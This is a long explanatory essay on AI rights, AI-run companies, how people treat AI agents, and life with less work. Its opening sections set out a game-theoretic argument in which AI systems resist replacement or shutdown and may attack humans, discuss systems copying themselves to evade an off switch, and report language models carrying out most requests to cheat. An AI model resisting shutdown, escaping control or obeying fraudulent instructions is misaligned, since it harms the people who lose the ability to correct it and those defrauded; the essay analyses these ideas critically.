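Salib and Goldstein argue for AI rights as a way to protect humans, without assuming that AI systems are conscious. They consider systems that can plan, have some goals people don't share, and are roughly as capable as humans. Such systems could fight humans but couldn't be sure of winning.

The law currently treats an AI system as its owner's property. If a system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, the owner will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The system can't achieve its own goals once it has been replaced, so it has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives people more reason to shut it down.

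Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack includes switching the system off or retraining it. Yang and Zhai, by contrast, suggest recalibrating the goals of criminal AI agents as a form of rehabilitation. In each cell below, the first number is the AI systems' payoff and the second is the humans':

| Without rights | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
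|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI systems ignore | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore them, the systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humans. The systems do better by attacking in either case, and so do humans, so both sides end up with 1,000 when peace would have given them 3,000 each. Threatening AI systems with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect people to switch them off.

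A right not to be deleted might help, but only if there is enough to divide between people and AI systems. Suppose people make AI systems work for them and the systems obey. The systems will rebel unless they get more than 1,000, and people would rather leave the systems alone unless they themselves get more than 3,000. A total of 5,000 could be split into 1,500 for the systems and 3,500 for people, but no split of 3,999 would satisfy both. People also lose a unit for every unit the systems gain from this right, so the systems have reason to doubt that people will keep their promise to respect it.

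People and AI systems can both gain from contracts with each other. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for compute to use as it likes. A court could enforce that bargain, but it couldn't enforce a general promise of peace, because a successful attack might leave no court to hear the case. The system would also need property rights, or its owner could confiscate the compute. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized merchants' assets and so made foreigners reluctant to do business with Portuguese traders. They also propose a right to sue for damage, so that nobody could get better terms by threatening to destroy the system.

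In the model, each trade gives both sides 3. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001, which is more than a successful attack would have brought:

| With rights to contract, own and sue | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI systems trade | 0 / 5,000 | over 5,000 / over 5,000 |

### How much trust peace needs

Salib and Goldstein say cooperation becomes the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does, but their table doesn't support this. If humans attack, AI systems do better by attacking (1,000) than by trying to trade (0). Trading is best only for a side that expects the other to trade too, so mutual attack remains a possible outcome.

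Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, and the AI systems think humans will attack with probability p. Trading is the better choice if

6,000 × (1 − p) > 1,000 × p + 5,000 × (1 − p)

This holds when p is below 50%. If trade is worth only 5,100, the systems will attack unless they think the chance of a human attack is below about 9%. If it is worth 15,000, they can tolerate a risk of up to 91%. Rights therefore make peace possible, but people and AI systems would also have to convince each other that they meant to keep it.

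The model also doesn't account for impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that if the players valued later trades less, peace would generally just require more trades. But if each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, so attacking is still more attractive. Trade is worth more than 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. The payoffs are illustrative, so these thresholds aren't predictions, but they do show that a side that expects profitable trade to end soon has less reason to keep the peace.

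Salib and Goldstein support their argument with evidence from human conflicts. Religious violence is less common today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These findings make it plausible that trade discourages violence, but neither case involves a side that can copy itself or may soon manage without the other.

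### When people have little to sell

Salib and Goldstein concede that their argument fails if people have nothing valuable to offer. They expect human work to remain useful for a long time because robots may be slow to master delicate tasks and people may keep a comparative advantage even after AI can do everything better.

Restrepo's model suggests that comparative advantage might not be enough to discourage AI systems from attacking people. Trade discourages an attack only if it leaves the AI systems better off, and a positive human wage doesn't guarantee that. Once AI systems can do every job in the bread-and-wine example, each winemaker is paid everything she adds to output, so the owners of compute receive the same number of meals whether or not anybody else works. If AI systems owned the compute, they would be no worse off without their human workers.

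People could also sell land and other resources, but Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this gives AI systems a reason for peace only until the sales are complete. Renting out the land would make the relationship last longer, but a tenant who must pay rent forever also has more to gain by seizing the land.

Even if people and AI systems stayed at peace, people could end up with little economic power, because patient AI systems with property rights could legally accumulate more and more resources, as Korinek described. Legislators could let AI systems earn money but cap how much they own. A low cap would make it harder for AI systems to outcompete people, but would also give them less to lose in a conflict.

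Denying AI systems property might not prevent people from being outcompeted either. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe a model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines tend to multiply faster than ordinary ones. If the market can't reliably tell the two kinds apart, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. If one machine in a million were a mutant, and mutants multiplied 10% faster than other machines in each generation, they would become the majority after about 145 generations. Hoel and Aguirre recommend registering AI systems, which might help if inspectors could also check what the systems were copying.

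### Rights and the off switch

If AI systems had rights, people might find it harder to stop a dangerous one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the law could still allow a shutdown, because courts already balance people's rights against each other and can restrict them through a fair procedure. But a hearing takes time, and software can copy itself in seconds. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that people can take an AI system offline temporarily without permanently harming it, so the authorities could suspend a system first and hold the hearing afterwards. The system would have less reason to resist if it trusted the court to switch it back on when it had done nothing wrong.

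*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes much stronger protection, under which an AI system would own its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and the compute it needs to exist. This ownership would be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. That would conflict with ordinary commerce, because a creditor couldn't seize the hardware of a system that failed to pay its debts. People who go bankrupt can also keep some belongings, but an AI system could make a thousand copies of itself, each needing protected hardware. The proposal doesn't specify which systems would qualify or how to count copies, so its cost can't be estimated.

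### Electronic persons and state bans

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" in the long run. The robots would have been liable for any damage they caused. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter the following year, and the Commission never proposed legislation to adopt it. In 2020, the Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

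Several American states have gone further and ruled the idea out. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four that explicitly prohibit AI personhood; Idaho and Utah are among them. More bills appeared in 2026:

- In Oklahoma, Representative Cody Maynard proposed a ban because he thinks AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026).
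- A Missouri Senate bill would declare AI nonsentient and bar it from owning property, marrying, or serving as a company's manager or director. KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) reports that the state's Chamber of Commerce expects its unclear definitions to lead to lawsuits.
- In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill in September that would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability, reports James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

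Maynard also worries that companies could blame their AI for accidents. A state can prevent this without deciding whether AI is a person. California, for example, no longer lets defendants argue that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). If Missouri declared AI nonsentient, its courts would have to treat it that way, but whether any AI system has feelings would remain an open question.

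### Companies run by software

A company is already a legal person, so an AI system might get many of a legal person's powers by running one. John Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, co-wrote a 2023 essay in Science arguing that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge (recounted in Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026).

Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, has said that AI probably couldn't start a limited liability company because the process includes "human touches", according to Government Technology. But a person could set up the company and then leave. The law professor Shawn Bayern has described a way to do this, in which the founder signs an agreement binding the company to follow a program's decisions, then withdraws. It is uncertain whether courts would accept a company with no human members.

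The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June, would create an "artificial intelligence company" with an AI agent as its manager. The state would test such companies for 30 months, though legislators are unlikely to take up the bill before 2027. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue in Fortune that giving an autonomous system a legal form would make its conduct traceable and give injured people somebody to sue. Nay has a commercial interest in the proposal because his company is the state's partner in it.

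An AIC could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name, but only its member could decide to sue. It must have exactly one member, who may be a person or a Delaware business. The member receives the profits, can retrain the agent, and can dissolve the company at any time. A company that loses its member must close. The agent would have a manager's powers but couldn't keep what it earned, so an AIC would do little to create the incentive for peace that Salib and Goldstein describe.

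The member would not usually be liable for the AIC's debts if it had enough capital. A business owner could therefore let an agent take risks without endangering her own savings, as owners of ordinary companies already can. She would lose this protection if she used the AIC for fraud or knowingly let it operate outside its stated purpose.

In April 2026 Delaware's governor signed a law that bars AI agents from holding nursing or medical licences, according to BillSponsor's *Delaware House Bill 191* (2026). An agent might therefore be able to run a Delaware company but not work there as a nurse. If Missouri passed its ban on AI managers, Missouri businesses might still register in Delaware, because American courts generally decide a company's internal affairs under the law of the state where it is registered.

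Hoel and Aguirre regard machine-only companies as a step towards disempowering people. The Delaware draft reduces that risk by requiring a member, but its definition of a member doesn't require human owners. An AIC can't be the member of another AIC, but an ordinary Delaware LLC can. If Bayern's route works, that LLC might have no human members, and the profits would go to a company that nobody owned. Delaware could close this gap by requiring every AIC to name a living person who ultimately owns it.

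## How do people treat AI systems as trading partners, colleagues and managers?

Even if Delaware let an AI agent manage a company, customers might not deal honestly with the agent and staff might not take its instructions seriously. Researchers have tested how people treat AI systems in games played for small sums of money, and more recently in hiring and other paid work.

### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

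The trust game is a simple model of a deal in which one side has to go first. The first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player can then cooperate, which gives both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) used economic games to compare how people treat humans and AI agents. People expected AI agents to cooperate about as often as humans, but cooperated less with them than with humans. They felt guilty about exploiting a human but not an AI agent.

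Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 Americans from the earlier research. These are the shares of second players who cooperated in the trust game:

| Country | With a human | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 34% |
| Japan | 66% | 56% |

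The second players already knew that their partner had trusted them, so fear of what the AI would do next can't explain the American result. Americans also cooperated less with AI than with humans (36% against 49%) in the prisoner's dilemma, where both players choose at the same time. Japanese players cooperated with AI and humans at almost the same rate. Americans who had exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 0.7 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, while Japanese players who had done so averaged 2.5.

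People who exploit AI agents may eventually be worse off for it. An agent in the first role gives up a certain 30 points for a chance of 70, so trusting is worthwhile only if at least 43% of its partners cooperate. By trusting, it would average 39 points at the Japanese cooperation rate but about 24 at the American rate, where its owner would do better to have it refuse the deal.

Karpus and colleagues' claim that exploitation of AI is absent in Japan is a little too strong. In the trust game, Japanese players cooperated with AI ten percentage points less than with humans, and an experiment with roughly 70 people in each group can easily fail to confirm a real difference of that size. The evidence that Japanese players exploited AI less than Americans did is much firmer. The Japanese games took place in mid-2021, before ChatGPT existed, so behaviour in either country may have changed since.

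### Bargaining with ChatGPT

The instructions in these games described points that the AI agent could earn, but no person who would benefit from them. A player who took the 100 points could reasonably think nobody had lost anything. When someone cheats a company's purchasing agent, however, the company bears the loss.

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) found that people treated ChatGPT worse than they treated humans, even when it was acting for a real person. In the main experiment, 2,905 people played five games in which ChatGPT made some decisions on behalf of a participant whose earnings depended on the result. In the trust game, 62% trusted ChatGPT, compared with 74% who trusted a human.

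The experiment also included the ultimatum game, a basic form of bargaining. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People offered about 6% less when ChatGPT, rather than a human, would decide whether to accept. When ChatGPT made the offer, the minimum they would accept was about 1% higher. These effects are modest, but a company whose agents negotiate thousands of purchases would notice a 6% worse offer.

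People in the American trust game expected AI agents to be as cooperative as humans, but Dvorak and colleagues' participants rated AI as less trustworthy. The instructions may explain part of the difference. Karpus and colleagues told players that the agent's developers were making it sensitive to outcomes in the way a human is, whereas Dvorak and colleagues used ChatGPT, which many people already had an opinion about.

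Dvorak and colleagues also tried personalising ChatGPT with its user's answers to seven questions, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency. Other players treated the personalised version no better. But when players couldn't tell whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved much as they did towards a human, even though they expected other people to delegate. This gives firms a reason to hide their use of AI agents. Participants seem to have been tempted to hide theirs too, since they delegated 41% of decisions when their partner wouldn't find out and 38% when their partner would.

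### Asking a machine to cheat

People may also behave worse when an AI agent acts on their behalf. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked participants to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent per reported point. Honest reports would earn 35 cents, and claiming a six every time would earn 60.

Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had to delegate the reports to a simple program in one of three ways. They could write a rule for each possible roll, choose example data to train the program, or turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The 597 participants became much less honest as their instructions became vaguer:

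| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing rules | about 75% |
| By choosing training data | about 50% |
| By setting a goal | about 15% |

People who turn a dial towards profit can get a false report without specifying it, whereas people who write rules have to spell out the lie, for example by telling the program to report a six whenever the die shows a three. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and they cheated at similar rates.

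The 15% figure depends on counting every setting short of maximum accuracy as at least partial cheating. Some people may have chosen the middle of the dial without picturing any false reports. However, changing the dial's labels gave similar results. Employers also often give instructions without picturing the misconduct that could follow. A landlord, for example, may tell a pricing program to raise revenue without asking it to break the law. Köbis and colleagues mention a rental pricing program that fixed prices illegally and was marketed with a promise to use every chance to raise them.

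When participants could write their instructions in ordinary language, about 25% asked for some cheating. In the die game, they didn't ask language models to cheat more than they asked human agents to. In another experiment, participants had to report earnings subject to a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income, slightly less than the 85.0% they intended human agents to declare.

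Human and machine agents differed far more in their responses. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40% of requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die game and about 60% in the tax game. In the die game, about 14 of every 100 participants asked a machine to cheat fully. At these rates, machines would carry out about 13 of those 14 requests, and human agents would carry out four to six.

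Telling the models in general terms that dishonesty was wrong often failed to stop them. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls worked best, especially when the researchers added it to the end of the participant's own instructions, but a company would struggle to write such a ban for every kind of fraud. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. The finding about people should stay valid for longer. An employee who won't falsify an invoice protects customers from her employer, and they lose that protection if the firm replaces her with AI agents that don't refuse.

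Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found this in a game where group members must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. The two findings are compatible because committing an agent in advance to contribute is a different task from telling it to report a die roll.

### Working with AI

People tend to delegate work to an AI colleague when they share a task. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. Much like a human partner, the agent could write text, send messages, and choose or generate images. People working with AI delegated 17% more and sent 25% more messages about the task than people working with another person. They produced 50% more advertisements per worker, with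 better text but no better images, and the advertisements were more alike.

Human workers have to think about how using AI looks to others. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. Their chance of a longer contract depended on feedback from an evaluator. Workers followed the recommendations less often when the evaluator could see how much they relied on them, which made their work worse. Since they had no reason to trust the AI less in that condition, they were apparently worried about looking lazy or unskilled. Managers who want staff to use AI may therefore get further by changing how they evaluate staff than by buying a better model.

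Surveys of office workers also suggest open resistance. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) describes an April survey of 2,400 people, half of them senior executives. Among employees, 29% admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, as did 44% of the youngest workers. Some had deliberately produced poor work to make AI look ineffective. But the survey also counted using unapproved AI systems or pasting company information into public ones as sabotage. Some workers may do this because they like AI, so the 29% may overstate hostility. Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, helped run the survey.

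Pay could matter as much as attitudes. In August 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba gave 302 randomly chosen workers, out of 647 in customer service, an AI agent to supervise. According to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), Alibaba paid these workers for every chat that AI was eligible to handle, whether they or the agent handled it. Workers therefore didn't lose piecework income by helping the agent succeed, although they could still fear losing their jobs later.

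These colleagues were all software. Workers may treat a robot differently from a program that writes advertisements, because a robot takes up space and can injure somebody. The NOMIS Foundation's *Ophelia Deroy*, a summary of the 2021 games research, warns that people may exploit co-working robots and self-driving cars. Suppose a broken-down truck narrows a road so that two cars can pass each other only if both slow down. If drivers learn that driverless cars always give way, they can push through and make the driverless car's passengers wait. The games make this plausible, but people played them on a screen with no risk of a crash, so a proper test would need to observe people on real roads and in warehouses.

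### An AI system conducts the interview

The most informative workplace experiment, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), studied job interviews at a recruitment company that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. It randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI. A human recruiter always reviewed the interview and a written test, then decided whether to make an offer.

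Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* compares job applicants interviewed by AI with applicants interviewed by human recruiters at the same company. Of every 1,000 applicants, about 97 in the AI group received an offer, compared with 87 in the human group, an increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Most of the company's recruiters had expected the AI interviews to be worse.

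Lenient recruiters probably don't fully explain the extra offers in the AI group, because leniency should have let in worse workers. Among people who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to still be there after a month. The revised paper, *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), adds that the people hired were no less productive. Some leniency is still possible, because recruiters reviewed only the AI system's interviews and their own, and they may have been harder on their own. Jabarian and Henkel think the AI system collected more useful information because it covered the required topics more consistently.

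Applicants rated AI and human interviews about equally, except that the AI interviews felt less natural. In the AI group, 3.3% of applicants reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% in the human group. When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI system, though not necessarily because they liked talking to it more. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that part of the attraction was being able to do the interview at any time, and someone who needs a job may care most about getting the interview done soon.

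When applicants could choose, 22% picked a human, but in the group with no choice, only 5% ended the interview because they didn't want to speak to an AI system. Many people who would prefer a human therefore seem to put up with AI when they have no alternative, so a low refusal rate is weak evidence that people approve.

*Better Together* (2025) reports less enthusiasm on another recruitment platform, where only 1,108 of the 4,323 applicants invited to an AI interview completed it. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and the researchers didn't invite a comparable group to a human interview of the same length. Many applicants may have been avoiding the effort rather than the AI.

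Letting applicants choose their interviewer can also hurt some of them. People with lower test scores picked the AI interviewer more often, so an employer could treat that choice as a sign of a weaker applicant. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model based on the same experiment. In the model, workers gain from having the choice if employers ignore it, but if employers use it to judge applicants, weaker applicants do worse than they would under random assignment, even when they know how employers will interpret their choice.

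*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, points out that these results come from one company and one kind of job. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory role at the recruitment company after the experiment ended. The company had no part in the analysis, and the researchers had registered their plans in advance.

### An AI system gives the orders

An AI manager that assigns work or hands out rewards has a more lasting effect on people's lives than the AI interviewer, which spoke to applicants once and had no power to reject them. In *Gender bias in perception of human managers extends to AI managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2026) put teams of three under a human or AI manager that chose the best performer. They presented some managers as male or female and gave others no gender. People's gender bias towards human managers extended to AI ones, so replacing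 a human manager with software doesn't by itself remove that bias.

In a similar experiment, *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) told participants that an AI manager would reward the best player, but chose the winner at random. This is a sensible way to study how people react to an AI manager's decision, since the winners and losers differ only by luck. It can't show whether workers would accept an AI manager that really judged them, or how they would feel after a year of its decisions.

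In interviews reported in *From Tool to Agent* (2026), workers said they felt expected to assume that the AI system's assignments were correct. They had fewer opportunities to ask questions or negotiate an exception. One worker said, "I miss the connections I had with managers or even other workers". Firms can repair some of this by giving staff a person to complain to, but only if that person has the authority to overrule the system.

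Managers may see the same technology very differently from employees. Hannu Rauma, who was struggling to manage 83 employees at a Canadian marketing agency, says in the BBC's *Would having an AI boss be better than your current human one?* that using AI to help him has "added years to my life". But a conversation that tires a manager may be an employee's only chance to explain why she can't work on a particular day. Neither account shows how common these experiences are, but a firm that asked only its managers about an AI system would not learn what its staff had lost.

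### Which jobs would people let AI take?

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey by Simon Friis and James Riley that separates opposition to automation based on performance from opposition based on principle. If someone objects to an AI accountant because it makes mistakes, the objection should disappear once the mistakes do. But a better machine won't change the mind of someone who thinks a machine should never hear a confession.

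Friis and Riley asked 2,357 American adults to rate a sample of 940 occupations, first with AI as it was and then with AI that did the job better than humans at lower cost. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%. According to Search Engine Journal, about 12% of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and athletes, drew strong moral resistance however good the AI was. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, puts respondents' support for AI as an aid at 94 to 96%.

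The overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any one job. The survey in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) collected 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation. If the ratings were yes-or-no answers and half the raters approved, the margin of error for one occupation would be about 20 percentage points. The percentages also weight every occupation equally, so 12% of occupations could account for far more or far less than 12% of jobs.

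Imas expects childcare workers to be among those who prosper in the relational sector, and the survey supports him. But respondents can express moral disapproval without having to pay for a human carer. People may also care less about who did the work when they buy a product. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found in *Creative destruction* that telling customers a person had designed a computer game didn't make them willing to pay more for it.

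### Do people get used to AI?

The same people gave both the 30% and the 58% answers in one survey, and they were guessing how they would feel about an AI system they had never encountered, so the rise is not a reliable forecast of growing acceptance. People can guess badly, as the recruiters did even about results in their own profession. People might accept better AI sooner than they expect, or turn against it when a relative loses her job.

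Comparing experienced users with beginners doesn't solve the problem. Dvorak and colleagues found that people who had used ChatGPT before didn't treat it significantly better in the games. Even if they had, people who already trusted AI might have been more likely to try it. After participants in a study by Köbis and colleagues had tried delegating a task, 74% said they would rather do it themselves next time. But they were reacting to one short, rather dull task, and they might feel differently about something they hate doing, such as their tax return.

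The interview experiment followed people for a month after they started work, but it recorded whether they kept their jobs, not whether they had become more comfortable with AI. In the random-reward experiment, people answered questions about their AI manager before and after its decision, but within a single session. Neither experiment can show whether people adapt to AI.

A better test would be to survey the same workers every few months, starting before their employer introduces an AI manager. Researchers could ask whether workers trust it and record how often they appeal against its decisions or find another job. Researchers would also need to keep track of those who leave, because if the unhappiest workers quit and only those who remained were surveyed, average approval would rise even if nobody had changed their mind.

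## How would people live if their work mattered less?

A worker who quits her job loses her wages, her reason to get up at seven, the people she ate lunch with, and an easy answer when strangers ask what she does. If machines did most of the work, dividends or government payments might replace the wages, but it is less obvious what would replace the rest.

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda studied this loss in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large employer, a textile factory, closed during the Great Depression. The villagers had plenty of free time, but their days became chaotic and gave them little pleasure. One woman said she wanted the factory back, and not only for the money, because someone stuck alone at home "isn't really alive".

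Jahoda later turned these observations into a theory, which *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) describes and tests. A job's obvious function is to provide an income, but it also has five unintended, or "latent", functions: it gives people a structure for their time, contact with others outside the family, a sense of being useful, status, and a reason to be active. Jahoda thought hobbies and voluntary work could supply some of these, but rarely enough of them.

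Bargaining power is missing from her list. A nurse whose hospital would struggle without her can ask for better shifts, and nurses who strike together can pressure a government.

### Lost income or lost work?

The people of Marienthal lost their wages and work at the same time, so their experience can't show which loss did more harm. Paul and colleagues combined 106 studies that measured Jahoda's functions. The first two columns below show how far unemployed and retired people score below employed people on each function, in standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ). The last column shows how strongly each function predicts mental health when the others stay the same.

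| What a job provides | Gap for unemployed people | Gap for retired people | Link with mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.73 | no clear gap | 0.20 |
| Sense of being useful | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | no clear gap | 0.15 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Multiplying each gap by the strength of its link with mental health gives a rough idea of how much it matters. For unemployed people, the products add up to 0.46, and money accounts for about a third of that. For retired people, the total is only 0.19, because the things they lack most, contact and activity, have the weakest links with mental health. But these links are correlations. Depression can lead people to lose their jobs and make their days feel empty, so this calculation probably overstates the harm of losing a job.

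The pattern does fit a contrast that *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) draws from earlier research. Losing a job tends to damage people's health and even their children's schooling, whereas retirement on average makes people happier. Korinek and Juelfs think it helps that society regards retirement as a reward for decades of work. Retirees have also usually had time to plan, and they don't have to keep applying for jobs.

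Paul and colleagues disagree with Jahoda's view that modern welfare states had largely removed the financial harm of unemployment. Most of their studies come from Australia, North America and western Europe, and unemployed people there still reported serious money problems. More generous benefits would therefore help, but on the rough arithmetic above, closing the whole money gap would still leave about two thirds of the predicted harm.

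### A job compared with the same money

An experiment among Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh separated the effects of work and income more clearly. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) randomly divided 745 adults into three groups. One group received a part-time job, another received the same weekly pay for answering a survey, and the third received only a small survey fee. The job lasted eight weeks and took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week. Workers walked around their part of the camp and recorded what their neighbours were doing.

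The job raised an index of wellbeing by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the small fee. The money alone raised it by 0.06, too little to distinguish from no effect. People with the job were ten percentage points less likely to be depressed. When the job ended, 69% of them were willing to work another week without pay, and most of those would turn down $2.50 for an easier activity to do so.

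Jahoda's theory explains these gains only partly. The workers felt more valuable to their families, which resembles status, but Hussam and colleagues found little evidence that contact with others or service to the community caused the gains. They also warn against applying the result elsewhere. The refugees could not legally take formal jobs, only 11% had worked in the previous month, and 78% met the study's threshold for depression. People with a comfortable income, a car and a choice of evening classes have many more ways to fill a day.

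### Money without a job

OpenResearch's trial in two US states gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions, and gave another 2,000 people $50 a month for comparison. The recipients of the larger payments were aged 21 to 40, and the money raised their household income by about 40%. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the share of these recipients in the labour market fell by 3.9 percentage points. Recipients and their partners each worked one to two hours a week less. For each dollar of payment, the household earned about 29 cents less from other sources.

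Recipients used the time mainly for leisure. They didn't spend noticeably more time on childcare or exercise, and they didn't find better jobs. Their wellbeing improved in the first year but then returned to the comparison group's level.

So the money did not make people happier for long, but working a little less did not make them unhappier either. The second finding is weak evidence about people who stop working altogether, because only about four in 100 recipients left the labour market. If each of those four became half a standard deviation less happy, the average for all recipients would fall by 0.02 standard deviations, which the trial could easily miss.

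OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that recipients under 30 were about four percentage points less likely to have a job, while those over 30 showed no significant change. Some of the younger recipients may have been studying instead, though the evidence for that is weak.

Many smaller trials have found no fall in work. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, counts at least 122 American pilots since 2017. In the 30 randomised pilots with published employment results, the payments raised employment by 0.8 percentage points on average. Jain Family Institute's *Guaranteed Income Pilots* (2024) also found that payments did not appreciably discourage work. But the 122 pilots paid about $12,000 per recipient in total, compared with $36,000 in OpenResearch's trial, and a small payment that will soon end gives people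 little reason to leave a job.

Lottery winners can receive enough money to stop working for good. Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients in their guaranteed-income trial cut back on work more than the winners in two lottery studies and less than those in a third. Winners' decisions may not be typical, since lottery players tend to be richer than people on a guaranteed income and are perhaps more willing to take risks. Hours worked also don't show whether the winners missed their jobs.

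### When should a society encourage work?

Korinek and Juelfs ask what a planner who cared equally about everyone's welfare would do as machines took over production. The planner would share income equally and let people stop working as output grew, starting with those who produced little and didn't enjoy their jobs. People who loved their work enough could continue even if it produced nothing of market value.

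The planner would encourage someone to work only if the work benefited others in ways her pay didn't reflect, or if she underestimated what she herself got out of it. In simplified form, the right subsidy for an hour of work is

subsidy = benefit to others + (actual benefit to the worker − benefit she expects)

where "benefit" leaves out her pay. Suppose a man could earn $8 an hour repairing bicycles, and an hour of free time is worth $15 to him. He expects to get $3 worth of enjoyment from the job, so he compares $11 with $15 and stays at home. In fact he would enjoy it more than he thinks, by $2 an hour, and his neighbours would gain $4 because the workshop brings them together. The full value of his work is $17, so he ought to take the job, and a subsidy of $6 would persuade him. If he had judged his own enjoyment correctly and the neighbours gained nothing, the value would be at most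 $13, and the planner would leave him to his free time.

Work can also harm others, for example by adding to traffic, in which case the planner would discourage it. Because people disagree so much about these side effects, Korinek and Juelfs oppose making benefits conditional on work. They expect society could eventually find better ways to provide company and purpose.

They also cite a Gallup survey in which about 65% of American employees were not engaged in their jobs, and suggest that such people could stop working, receive less than their current wage, and be no worse off. That doesn't follow, because an employee who finds her job tedious may still miss the status it gives her. Status has the largest gap between employed and unemployed people in the table above.

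Korinek told Pethokoukis (2022), in *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, that finding meaning in work is largely a social construct that arose because people had to work to survive. He expects most people, especially the young, to adapt if their material needs are met, as people did when most families stopped growing their own food. But those families moved to other jobs, so the comparison doesn't show that people can adapt to having no job.

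### Bargaining power

The planner in this model is benevolent by assumption, so nobody needs to bargain with it. Real people have to deal with employers and officials who may not act in their interests.

A guaranteed income can give workers more bargaining power. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, two economists who evaluated a job guarantee in Austria, noted in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2023) that having an unconditional alternative improves the bargaining position of the worst off, both at work and in dealing with bureaucracies. In Korinek and Juelfs's model, payments also lead people to work less, which makes labor scarcer and raises wages.

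This holds only while employers need workers. Once a machine can do the nurse's job for less than she needs to live on, the hospital no longer has to worry that she might quit. Subsidising her job would give her back her routine and colleagues but little of her bargaining power, since the hospital could manage without her.

### Guaranteed jobs, shorter hours and education

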